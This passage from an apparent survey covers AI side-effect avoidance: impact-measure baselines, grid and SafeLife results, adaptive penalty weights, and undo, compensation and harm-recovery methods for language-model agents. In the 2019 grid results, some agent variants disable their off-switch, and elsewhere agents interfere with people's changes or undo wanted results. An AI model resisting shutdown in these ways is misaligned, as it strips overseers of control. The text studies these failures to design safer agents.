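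The second objection limits where the fix applies, but the third seems the most serious, because the fix itself creates the incentive. Switching the agent off as soon as it completes the task would avoid both that incentive and the unwanted offsetting, but it would also prevent any cleanup that has to wait until the task is done.

Their own proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram of which states cause which others. The agent could offset anything except the states that the goal state causes. In the belt example, the vase is whole because it left the belt, so the agent must leave it whole. In the door example, being at the store doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it. The proposal requires a correct graph of the environment and a distinct goal state. They leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

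Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest limiting the baseline to a window of time. The agent would choose a policy for the next few steps and compare the result with doing nothing over the same period. It would still close the door behind it, but would have no reason to reverse changes it made long ago. Naiff and Goel argue that late reversals are the dangerous ones, since people may already have made decisions based on the change. This is a good reason for a time limit, but time alone doesn't separate the two examples, because on a short belt the agent could rescue the vase and put it back within the same window. They accept this, arguing that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it happens quickly.

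Krakovna also discussed the choice of baseline in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). The stepwise baseline remains in use despite the door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that estimates the value of states in imagined situations and compares acting with doing nothing at each step. The paper gives the original reasons for the stepwise baseline, which are that the agent is penalized only once for each action and never for inaction.

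### Interference with other agents

The starting-state baseline avoids offsetting on the belt, but it can lead an agent to prevent changes that other people would make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in the 2018 paper with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer who will eat it. The starting state can't be restored once the sushi is eaten, so an agent that uses this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility takes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

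The 2020 paper defines this behaviour, interference, as departing from the baseline policy for a purpose other than the current task. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy earns more than the baseline policy. A simple future-task reward without a baseline fails this test, because once the sushi is eaten, no future task that involves it can be completed. With a baseline, the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive when actions and events have predictable results.

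Random events make the problem harder. Suppose that one time in ten, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop that person, but it should also not break the vase the other nine times. It therefore needs to compare its behaviour with what would have happened on this occasion, rather than with an average outcome. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but according to the paper, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

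### When doing nothing is unsafe

Every inaction baseline depends on what "doing nothing" means. Standing still is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but at almost any point on a winding road, an agent driving a car would crash if it did nothing. With a stepwise baseline, that agent can spill coffee over the seats without penalty, because a crash would have spilled it too. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

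Rollouts have a related weakness because they typically simulate the agent taking one action and then doing nothing. A robot that plans to jump and land therefore gets the penalty for jumping without landing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. A designer could also replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but would have to write a new one for each kind of task.

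In some environments, almost any action changes many things. A high penalty weight there keeps the agent from acting at all, while a low one allows real harm. Better prediction can make this worse, since an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them.

Impact measures also don't necessarily distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In an example from the same paper, an agent runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. To correct this, the designer has to say which changes matter, even though impact measures were meant to avoid the need to score side effects.

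Counting gains as well as losses creates another loophole. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that builds a second machine it does not control. The machine's abilities do not count as an increase in the agent's own, so the agent may avoid the penalty for gaining power. A penalty for losing abilities doesn't have this problem.

### Results in small grids

The 2020 paper tested the future-task reward in five grid puzzles. One is the sushi restaurant, and another has a vase on the shortest path. The third is the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the agent can push the box into a corner or to the side. In the last two, the agent has two or three coins to collect, with the same number of boxes in the way. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. The agent gets the reversibility reward for staying able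 to return to the starting state.

| Puzzle | No extra reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, no baseline | Future tasks, with baseline | Same, approximated by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and coins | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 |

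The reversibility reward fails whenever the task requires an irreversible action. Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so the agent loses the whole reward with its first coin and has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. With the future-task reward and a baseline, the agent made no mistakes in any puzzle where the reward could be calculated exactly. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as it did with no extra reward.

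In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five similar puzzles, and it passed them all. Changing any one design choice led to a failure. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch.

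A version that didn't look ahead also disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, preventing shutdown is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Waiting is worth 249 if the agent can still disable the switch one step later, so comparing single steps gives disabling it a penalty of 1 instead of 250.

None of the five puzzles included a case like the open door, where the agent should offset its own action, so the perfect score gives no evidence about the stepwise baseline's main weakness. The 2018 experiments also favored the method because the researchers chose the weight for each puzzle that gave the best results by the designer's true preferences. A designer who could measure those preferences would have less need for an impact measure.

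### Results in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem". SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It gets no points for leaving the green patterns alone, but the testers measure how much these differ from how they would have developed without the agent. A small disturbance can spread, and there are billions of possible states.

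Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impossible at this size. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward. They did not tell the agent about green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

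The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The last column describes an agent that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty | Simple penalty for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | higher | 28% | few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
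| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Create patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty worked well against side effects in the first three tasks because nothing changed unless the agent changed it. In the fourth task, cells appeared by themselves, and the agent wandered without doing its task. The advantage of attainable utility is clearest in that task, which is also the most like an environment with people in it.

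The size of the benefit is uncertain. In one series of runs on the easy task, the agent with the penalty caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the agent without one, but in another series with the same settings it caused just over half as many. The main experiments tested agents on the eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. Even when every episode used a new level, all the penalised versions tested did less damage than the agent without a penalty. The penalty affects only what the agent finally learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

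### Choosing the weight

In SafeLife, the final penalty weight λ was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. In the 2019 puzzles, an agent with λ above 1 never reached a goal that ended the episode. Ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equals λ and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

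Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that the range of good weights may be very narrow. If the designer lowers the weight in fixed steps, one step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati published their method for adjusting the weight while the agent is in use. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

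U(s, a) − λₜ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

U is the agent's own score for an action, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The scores qᵢ come from separate overseers, which can be any programs that rate actions, such as smaller language models, so nobody has to calculate attainable utilities. After each action, the weight changes to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one. It stays level if one action in ten does harm.

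They proved that the average harm over T actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline action. If λ̄ is 1 and λ₀ is 0, the limit is 21 per cent after 100 actions and about 11 per cent after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, but assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that someone observes the harm each time.

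The method stayed close to its targets in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The table shows the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Least harmful action every time | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
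| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a second game, violations fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, but reward also fell by about a quarter. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 determined what counted as a violation, so these figures depend on that model's judgement.

The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. This kind of baseline could also solve the door and belt problems. When the agent is outside the open door, the least harmful action is to close it, so walking away would carry a penalty. Once the vase is off the belt, the least harmful action is to leave it there. But this works only if a judge can identify the least harmful action, and attainable utility was designed to work without that information.

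Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed weight in a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the agent with a fixed weight of 0.2 did 88 units of harm and the adjusting agent did 61. In winter, the fixed-weight agent did 19 and the adjusting agent did 55, because the adjusting agent became less cautious and explored almost twice as many squares. Overman and Bayati regard this as the right trade-off. Over both seasons, though, the adjusting agent did slightly more harm, 116 units against 107. The comparison covers one run per season and a single fixed weight, so it shows that the agent adapts but not that it is safer.

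The method is poorly suited to rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With a target of 5 per cent and η = 0.1, the penalty weight falls by 0.005 after every harmless action. In the first game the weight peaked at 0.82 on average, so about 160 harmless actions in a row would reduce it to zero, and the agent would face the next danger with no penalty.

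## Preparing undo and compensation for language-model agents

A penalty that adjusts to past harm gives little protection against a rare and serious mistake. Agents that act through software tools can often undo a mistake, because many tools have a counterpart that reverses their effect. For example, an agent that can book a hotel room can usually cancel the booking. A designer can match each action with its counterpart before the agent starts, so the agent already knows how to respond when something goes wrong.

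### The saga pattern

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally runs a program as a transaction, so either all of the program's changes take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it usually locks every record the program uses until the program ends. If a program reserves seats on five flights and waits for the customer after each reservation, other customers who want those flights have to wait too.

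Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a program into smaller transactions T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The database guarantees that it will run either the whole saga,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or, if the saga has to stop after step j, the completed steps followed by their compensations in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

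Compensating for a step is different from restoring a saved copy. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations. The saga adds one, making 101, and then another customer books, making 102. Restoring the count to 100 would erase the other customer's booking, so the compensating transaction subtracts one instead. Other people can also see the results of a saga before it finishes, so the airline might turn someone away because of a seat that the saga later releases.

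The program has to name each step's compensating transaction, and any details it will need, by the time the step finishes. The database must also keep a safe copy of the code, because its record of past changes is not enough to run a compensation after a crash. If the program saved its progress after T₁ and the system crashes after T₂, the database can avoid cancelling everything by running C₂ to reverse the second step and then retrying it.

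A compensating transaction can itself fail, for example because of a bug that recurs on every attempt. The database can then neither finish the saga nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second version that works differently, or having a programmer repair the first while the saga waits. An agent would face the same problem if a hotel's cancellation page stopped working.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* considers transactions that succeed but that people later recognise as mistakes. Standard database recovery can't undo these because it reverses only unfinished work. Language-model agents make many mistakes of this kind, because a tool call can succeed even when the agent has chosen the wrong tool or file.

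### Booking a trip

For example, an agent might book a refundable 400-euro flight and a 300-euro hotel with a 60-euro cancellation fee, then email a client that the user will arrive on Tuesday. It then tries to book the only train to the client's town, but the train is sold out, so the agent compensates for its earlier steps in reverse order.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
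| Email the client | send a correction | the client knows about the trip and may have moved other meetings |
| Book the hotel | cancel the room | the 60-euro fee |
| Book the flight | cancel for a full refund | nothing, unless the user still needs a flight and the fare has gone up |

The user gets back 640 of the 700 euros. Every compensating step has worked, but the agent can't restore the client's calendar.

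The agent would have had less to repair if it had taken the steps in a better order. If the train ticket is also refundable, the agent can book the flight, the train and the hotel in that order, and email the client last. If the train is sold out, the agent only has to cancel the flight, which costs nothing. In general, an agent should first take the steps it can reverse for free, especially those likely to fail, and leave the irreversible ones until the end. This isn't always possible, because the client may have to agree to the date before the agent can book anything.

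The agent can also replace a step with a less committing one, which Chen (2026) calls a safe default in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or prepares a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. Chen wants to insure individual actions and base the charge on how much risk each adds compared with its safe default. The contract fixes the defaults in advance because an operator who could choose them later would pick whichever made the charge smallest. Saving a draft is avoidance in the narrow sense, but it gives the agent time to discover that the train is sold out before the email goes out.

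### Tracking what to cancel

A failure often affects only some of the earlier steps. If the hotel cancels the room but the dates stay the same, the agent has no reason to correct its email to the client.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system records each operation's inputs and results, the agent's reasons for it, and how to reverse it. It also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. When an operation fails, the system follows the graph to find which operations it has to compensate. In the paper's main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If one booking fails, they cancel what depends on it and replan only that part of the trip.

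The system stores this information outside the language models because models can lose track of it. In one test, Claude 3.7 planned a family's Thanksgiving dinner, then revised the plan when the father's flight was delayed three hours. The new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and 90 minutes for two hours of cooking, and moved dinner past its deadline. The model's instructions included all of these requirements. SagaLLM instead gives the travel and cooking rules to two separate checking agents, each with very little else to read. It returns to the last saved state, cancels the conflicting parts of the schedule, and plans again.

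Chang and Geng report that the system made plans significantly more consistent. But cancelling an entry in a dinner schedule is free, so the test is weak evidence of how the system handles refunds or fees. OpenAI's o1 also met all the dinner requirements without the system, although it added half an hour to one drive because of possible traffic. Better models may therefore need less help remembering rules, but they will still need a way to cancel a hotel booking. The paper's formal description is also too optimistic, because in it compensation restores the original state, while the paper's own flight-booking agent cancels "with applicable fees".

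A saga starts compensating when a step fails or the program gives up, but STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, can reverse a repair in which every command worked. As Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *POLAR*, STRATUS attempts a repair in small groups of actions and records each action. It uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep each group. If the repair has made matters worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions.

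If the measure counts only failed requests, STRATUS could keep a repair that restores the service but exposes customers' data. Restarting a server makes a fault worse for a minute, so if the groups of actions are too small, STRATUS could check in the middle of the restart and reverse a repair that was about to work.

### Looking for an undo before each call

Kang and colleagues designed their own system, POLAR, to check whether an agent could reverse a tool call before the agent makes it. A person first lists, for each tool that changes something, which other tools can reverse the change. Before each such call, POLAR looks up the current state and searches the list for a sequence of reversing steps. Each step u gets a score φ(u):

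- w if it is an exact inverse, where w is a number up to 1 for how confident the person is in the entry;
- w if it works only under some condition that currently holds, and 0 if the condition does not hold;
- w × (1 − loss) if it compensates for the change but leaves a loss, such as a fee;
- 0 if the change uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system.

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step,

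φ(π) = min φ(u).

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose w is 0.95 for every step of the trip. The refundable flight scores 0.95. The hotel's fee is a fifth of its price, so the hotel scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the list classifies email as an outside effect, the email scores 0. POLAR would allow the flight but block the hotel and the email, even if the user had asked for both. The minimum also doesn't reflect accumulated losses, so ten bookings that each lose 10 per cent score 0.855, the same as one such booking.

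The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. The table compares each model's average task reward with and without POLAR.

| Kind of task | Models that did better with POLAR | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.119 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.242 (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.060 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

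POLAR helped in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task, mainly with weaker models on airline tasks. A simple version of the saga approach, adapted from SagaLLM, helped in 7. In the retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these have outside effects, even though customers who ask for a return usually want those effects.

It is also unclear whether the search for reversing steps caused the gain. In a further test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. The airline list has none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gain may therefore have come from stopping a weak model from changing things. The tests also measured task success, not harm, and POLAR never carried out the reversing steps, so the results don't show whether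 those steps work.

### Classes of reversibility

Other researchers have proposed sorting tool calls into general classes, so that a designer can set one rule for each class. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses three, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five, numbered R0 to R4.

| Effect of the call | Zhai and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
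|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | idempotent | no separate class | not scored | R0 |
| The agent can restore the earlier state | reversible | reversible | inverse, sometimes with a condition | R1 |
| The agent can make up for it at a limited cost | compensable | compensatable | compensation with a loss | R2 |
| Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | no separate class | no separate class | no separate class | R3 |
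| Nothing can restore it or make up for it | irreversible | irreversible | score of 0 | R4 |

"Idempotent" usually describes an action that has the same result whether an agent takes it once or twice. Setting a file to read-only is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes the file's permissions. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

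R3 is useful because an agent often has less authority than the people around it. If it removes a colleague's access to a folder, an administrator may be able to restore it in a minute, but the agent can't. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act freely in R0 and act and then notify the user in R1. In R2, it should ask or stay within a budget the user has approved in advance. In R3, it should ask every time, and it should never take an R4 action on its own.

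Zhai and colleagues apply their classes to users who change their minds while the agent is working. If the agent has already taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new request, it can't avoid having to compensate for that step. If the step was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. A more capable model can't lessen these consequences once the agent has acted, so designers have to add cancellation tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

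Their method returns to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, reverses what it can after that point, and continues from there. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent threw away less than a tenth as much finished work. But the method also reverses later steps that don't conflict with anything. If the user asks for a different hotel after the agent has emailed the client, the agent sends a correction even though the email was right. A dependency graph like SagaLLM's would avoid this.

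### Why a disclosure cannot be undone

These schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. Each classification is right about a different effect. A correction repairs most of the damage if the email gives the wrong arrival day, but if it contains a list of salaries, the recipient will still know them after reading the correction.

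Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition. The third cannot be met after a disclosure, because no tool can remove what a person has learned.

The boundary is less clear when a message is only a side effect of another change. For example, moving a meeting may automatically notify everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by how easily the agent can move the meeting back, but they accept that a reviewer who takes the notifications into account may choose a higher class.

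Restoring an agent's memory does not undo its effects on the outside world. If an agent emails a client and then returns to an earlier saved point in its conversation, the client still has the email, but the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. The agent needs a separate log of outside effects that is not erased when its memory is restored, so that it can check the log before retrying anything.

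### Why a tool's label may be wrong

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers label their tools as read-only, destructive, or dealing with the outside world. Under the standard, an agent should not trust these labels unless it trusts whoever supplied them. Even an honest developer may not know how a particular company uses a tool.

Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. The class implied by the label was higher for 85 of these tools and lower for 33. Ten tools were labelled read-only although the researchers had classed them as irreversible. If an agent had to ask before any action in R2 or above, relying on the labels would have let it use 20 tools without asking, even though the researchers had put them in those classes.

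These differences don't measure how many labels are wrong, because the researchers' own classes were drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of these drafts, again with AI suggestions, he or she kept 75 and moved 67 to a higher class. Some differences also arise because the labels' small vocabulary cannot express that an action is compensable.

A single label also can't cover every use of a tool. A database SELECT command normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. One browser tool for searching a page has an option that saves the result to a file. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the request can send private data to the site's owner.

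The same action can be reversible in one program and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text typed into a rich-text editor. A designer would have to check the browser and the kind of editor before labeling "close tab" as reversible.

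### When others have acted on the change

Even a working undo can do harm if other people have since used the result of the original action. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original restored | original restored | original restored |
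| In another paragraph | later work lost | file left alone | later work kept |
| On the same line | later work lost | file left alone | file left alone |

Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it could also erase a colleague's work, and a test that checked only for the original text would have missed that loss. The other two methods never lost work, but they sometimes left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

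They found a similar problem in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The usual way for the agent to undo its latest recorded change was to go back one version. After a colleague added a newer version, this removed that version from the history and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A simple check that the latest version was still the agent's own prevented this.

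Such checks work when the later change is in the same file or project. They can't detect that the client has booked a room for Tuesday's meeting. *DART* (2026) calls a rollback semantically invalid if the software allows it but it no longer makes sense because of commitments that depend on the change. The paper proves that a system which permits every technically possible rollback will sometimes perform semantically invalid ones. An agent therefore has to know who may have relied on a change, and should contact them before reversing it. A change is usually easier to reverse in its first minute than after a week, so a short delay before it takes effect can be more useful than a long period for undoing it.

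### Extra approvals

The simplest protection against irreversible mistakes is for the agent to ask a person first, but it soon has to ask many questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and 29 attacks in which they could identify the agent's harmful action.

| When the agent has to ask | Questions in harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval |
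|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| According to the five classes, with extra checks on data leaving the system | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule added only nine questions, but it still averaged about 1.6 per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have gone ahead without interruption. The rule caught additional attacks only by treating web requests as possible leaks. People who have to approve so many harmless actions may stop reading the questions carefully.

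Preparing an undo barely reduced the number of questions. When the researchers assumed that the agent saved a copy before adding to a private file and so didn't have to ask, the harmless runs needed only one fewer question. Few of the recorded actions were edits of that kind.

With a budget, the agent may need to ask even fewer questions. Suppose the user allows it to risk up to 100 euros in cancellation fees. It can book the hotel with the 60-euro fee without asking, but has to ask before it books a second room on the same terms. Chen proposes a general version in which the agent starts with a risk budget. Before each action, it cautiously estimates how much risk the action adds compared with its safe default. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the agent acts and subtracts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise, it takes the safe default, asks a person, or does nothing.

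Chen proved that if there is, say, a 95 per cent chance that all the estimates are high enough, there is at least the same chance that the total added risk stays within B₀. Such estimates are easy to make for cancellation fees but are mostly guesswork for an email that might reveal a secret, so an agent should still ask before sending one.

### False confidence in undo

An undo button can make people more willing to let an agent act, whether or not the button works. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, an interface that shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently display. Before rolling anything back, it lists the steps it can undo and marks those it can't, so that users don't wrongly assume everything is reversible.

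In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface, although both interfaces replayed the same actions with the same outcomes. Some of this confidence is reasonable, because TaskVM has recovery functions that the chat interface lacks. But in a separate automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents without an undo function restored nothing in 3 and 5 trials, respectively.

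TaskVM also spends time checking the screen independently instead of relying on the agent's own report. It fully met the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots, but took about 2.2 times as long. The extra time may be reasonable for changing a customer's records, but probably not for sorting holiday photos.

Most research on agents that keep information between sessions doesn't deal with undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that only 27, or about 6 per cent, offered any way to roll back decisions based on stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving such information. The 435 works include surveys and older studies of human memory, so the 6 per cent is not the share of working agents that have an undo function. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback,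 so they are unlikely to have missed much of it through lack of effort.

None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it took. A designer who wants to rely on an undo function therefore has to test it, ideally on a copy of the real system in which someone else has made changes after the agent acted.

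## Recovering from harm that has already happened

Undo and compensation cover only the failures that a designer has prepared for. In other cases, nobody has written a reversing step, or the harm is discovered too late to use one. The agent then has to make a new plan that starts from a harmful state.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* gives the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a software vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate. Every step looks safe to the agent, but the update adds the computer to a group of machines that attack other people's systems. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, which is quick but may leave other traces of the attack. It could also roll back the update and scan for viruses, or restore the whole system from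 a backup. The most thorough response is to wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change every password and check the other computers on the network.

The study defines harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to one in the set S_safe of safe states. Let τ be the whole route, including every action and state along the way, and R(τ) a score for how well that route matches what people want. The agent looks for the policy

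π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe,

where s_T is the final state. The condition rules out routes that leave the computer dangerous, and the score decides among the rest. Two routes to the same final state can score differently, for instance if one of them cuts off the user's email for an hour. A state counts as safe once the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible, so an agent can meet the condition even if a lost file stays lost.

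Planning researchers have long studied plans that go wrong. In plan repair, an agent changes the rest of its plan when a step fails or a new constraint appears. In contingency planning, it plans branches in advance, such as taking the bus if the train is sold out. A saga's compensating steps are branches of this kind.

Both methods usually keep the original goal, but recovery may require the agent to drop it. Suppose the agent in the disk example deletes the log, which was the only record of last week's fault, and disk use is still 91 per cent. Under plan repair, the agent would look for another file to compress. To recover from the harm, it would first try to restore the log, and it might have to stop writing to the disk altogether, because new data can overwrite what remains of a deleted file.

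### What people want from a repair

To learn what people value, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent causes harm, along with recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices, and the researchers drew eight criteria from the explanations. A group of 230 people then rated pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on each criterion and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. This produced 1,130 judgements.

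The researchers estimated how much each criterion affected the choice with the model

P(chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ))),

where xᵢ is the plan's rating on criterion i. One extra point on that criterion multiplies the odds of choosing the plan by exp(βᵢ). The table converts the coefficients into percentages.

| Criterion | What a high rating means | Change in odds per extra point | Statistically significant |
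|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | the agent can finish the plan quickly | +29% | yes |
| Focus | the plan targets the core problem without unnecessary changes | +28% | yes |
| Side harms | the plan causes little new harm | +9% | no |
| Communication | the people affected learn what happened | +9% | no |
| Autonomy | users have a say | +6% | no |
| Likelihood of success | the plan will probably work | −2% | no |
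| Long-term resolution | the same harm will not recur | −8% | no |
| Comprehensiveness | the plan deals with every part of the harm | −27% | yes |

The researchers conclude that people prefer fast and tightly targeted repairs, even if they are less thorough. However, the figure for comprehensiveness compares plans with equal ratings on the other seven criteria. If a more thorough plan is no more likely to work or to prevent a recurrence, its extra steps may look like needless complication. The likelihood of success made no measurable difference, which is odd because few people would knowingly choose a repair that fails. The ratings may have been too noisy, or the plans too similar, to reveal an effect.

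An agent can often act quickly and still repair the damage thoroughly if it stops the ongoing harm first. For example, an infected computer might do 1 unit of harm per minute, and might take 1 minute to disconnect and 60 minutes to reinstall. Reinstalling while the computer is still online allows up to 60 units of harm, while disconnecting it before reinstalling allows 1 and leaves the computer just as clean.

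Preferences also depended on the situation. Communication and respect for the user's choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in scenarios about routing city traffic. Communication mattered less in scenarios about social media.

Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they seldom agreed much more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

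κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.15. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, this means that the two raters agreed on about 57.5 per cent of pairs.

The researchers interpret the low kappa as a real difference in values. In the first group, one person wanted to stop the damage at once and dismissed the other plan as mostly paperwork. Another, in a case with millions of dollars at stake, chose a plan that began to arrange restitution over one that only stopped further losses. But hurried or careless rating would also lower kappa, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Asking the same people twice would help, because someone with firm values should give the same answer both times. Either way, an agent that has time should ask the affected person what they want instead of relying on an average.

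### Choosing between recovery plans

BackBench, the study's benchmark, consists of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In each task, the agent has already caused harm, such as losing data or running malicious code, and has either 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. In one task, it has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The study describes a recovery in which the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right channel and explains the error.

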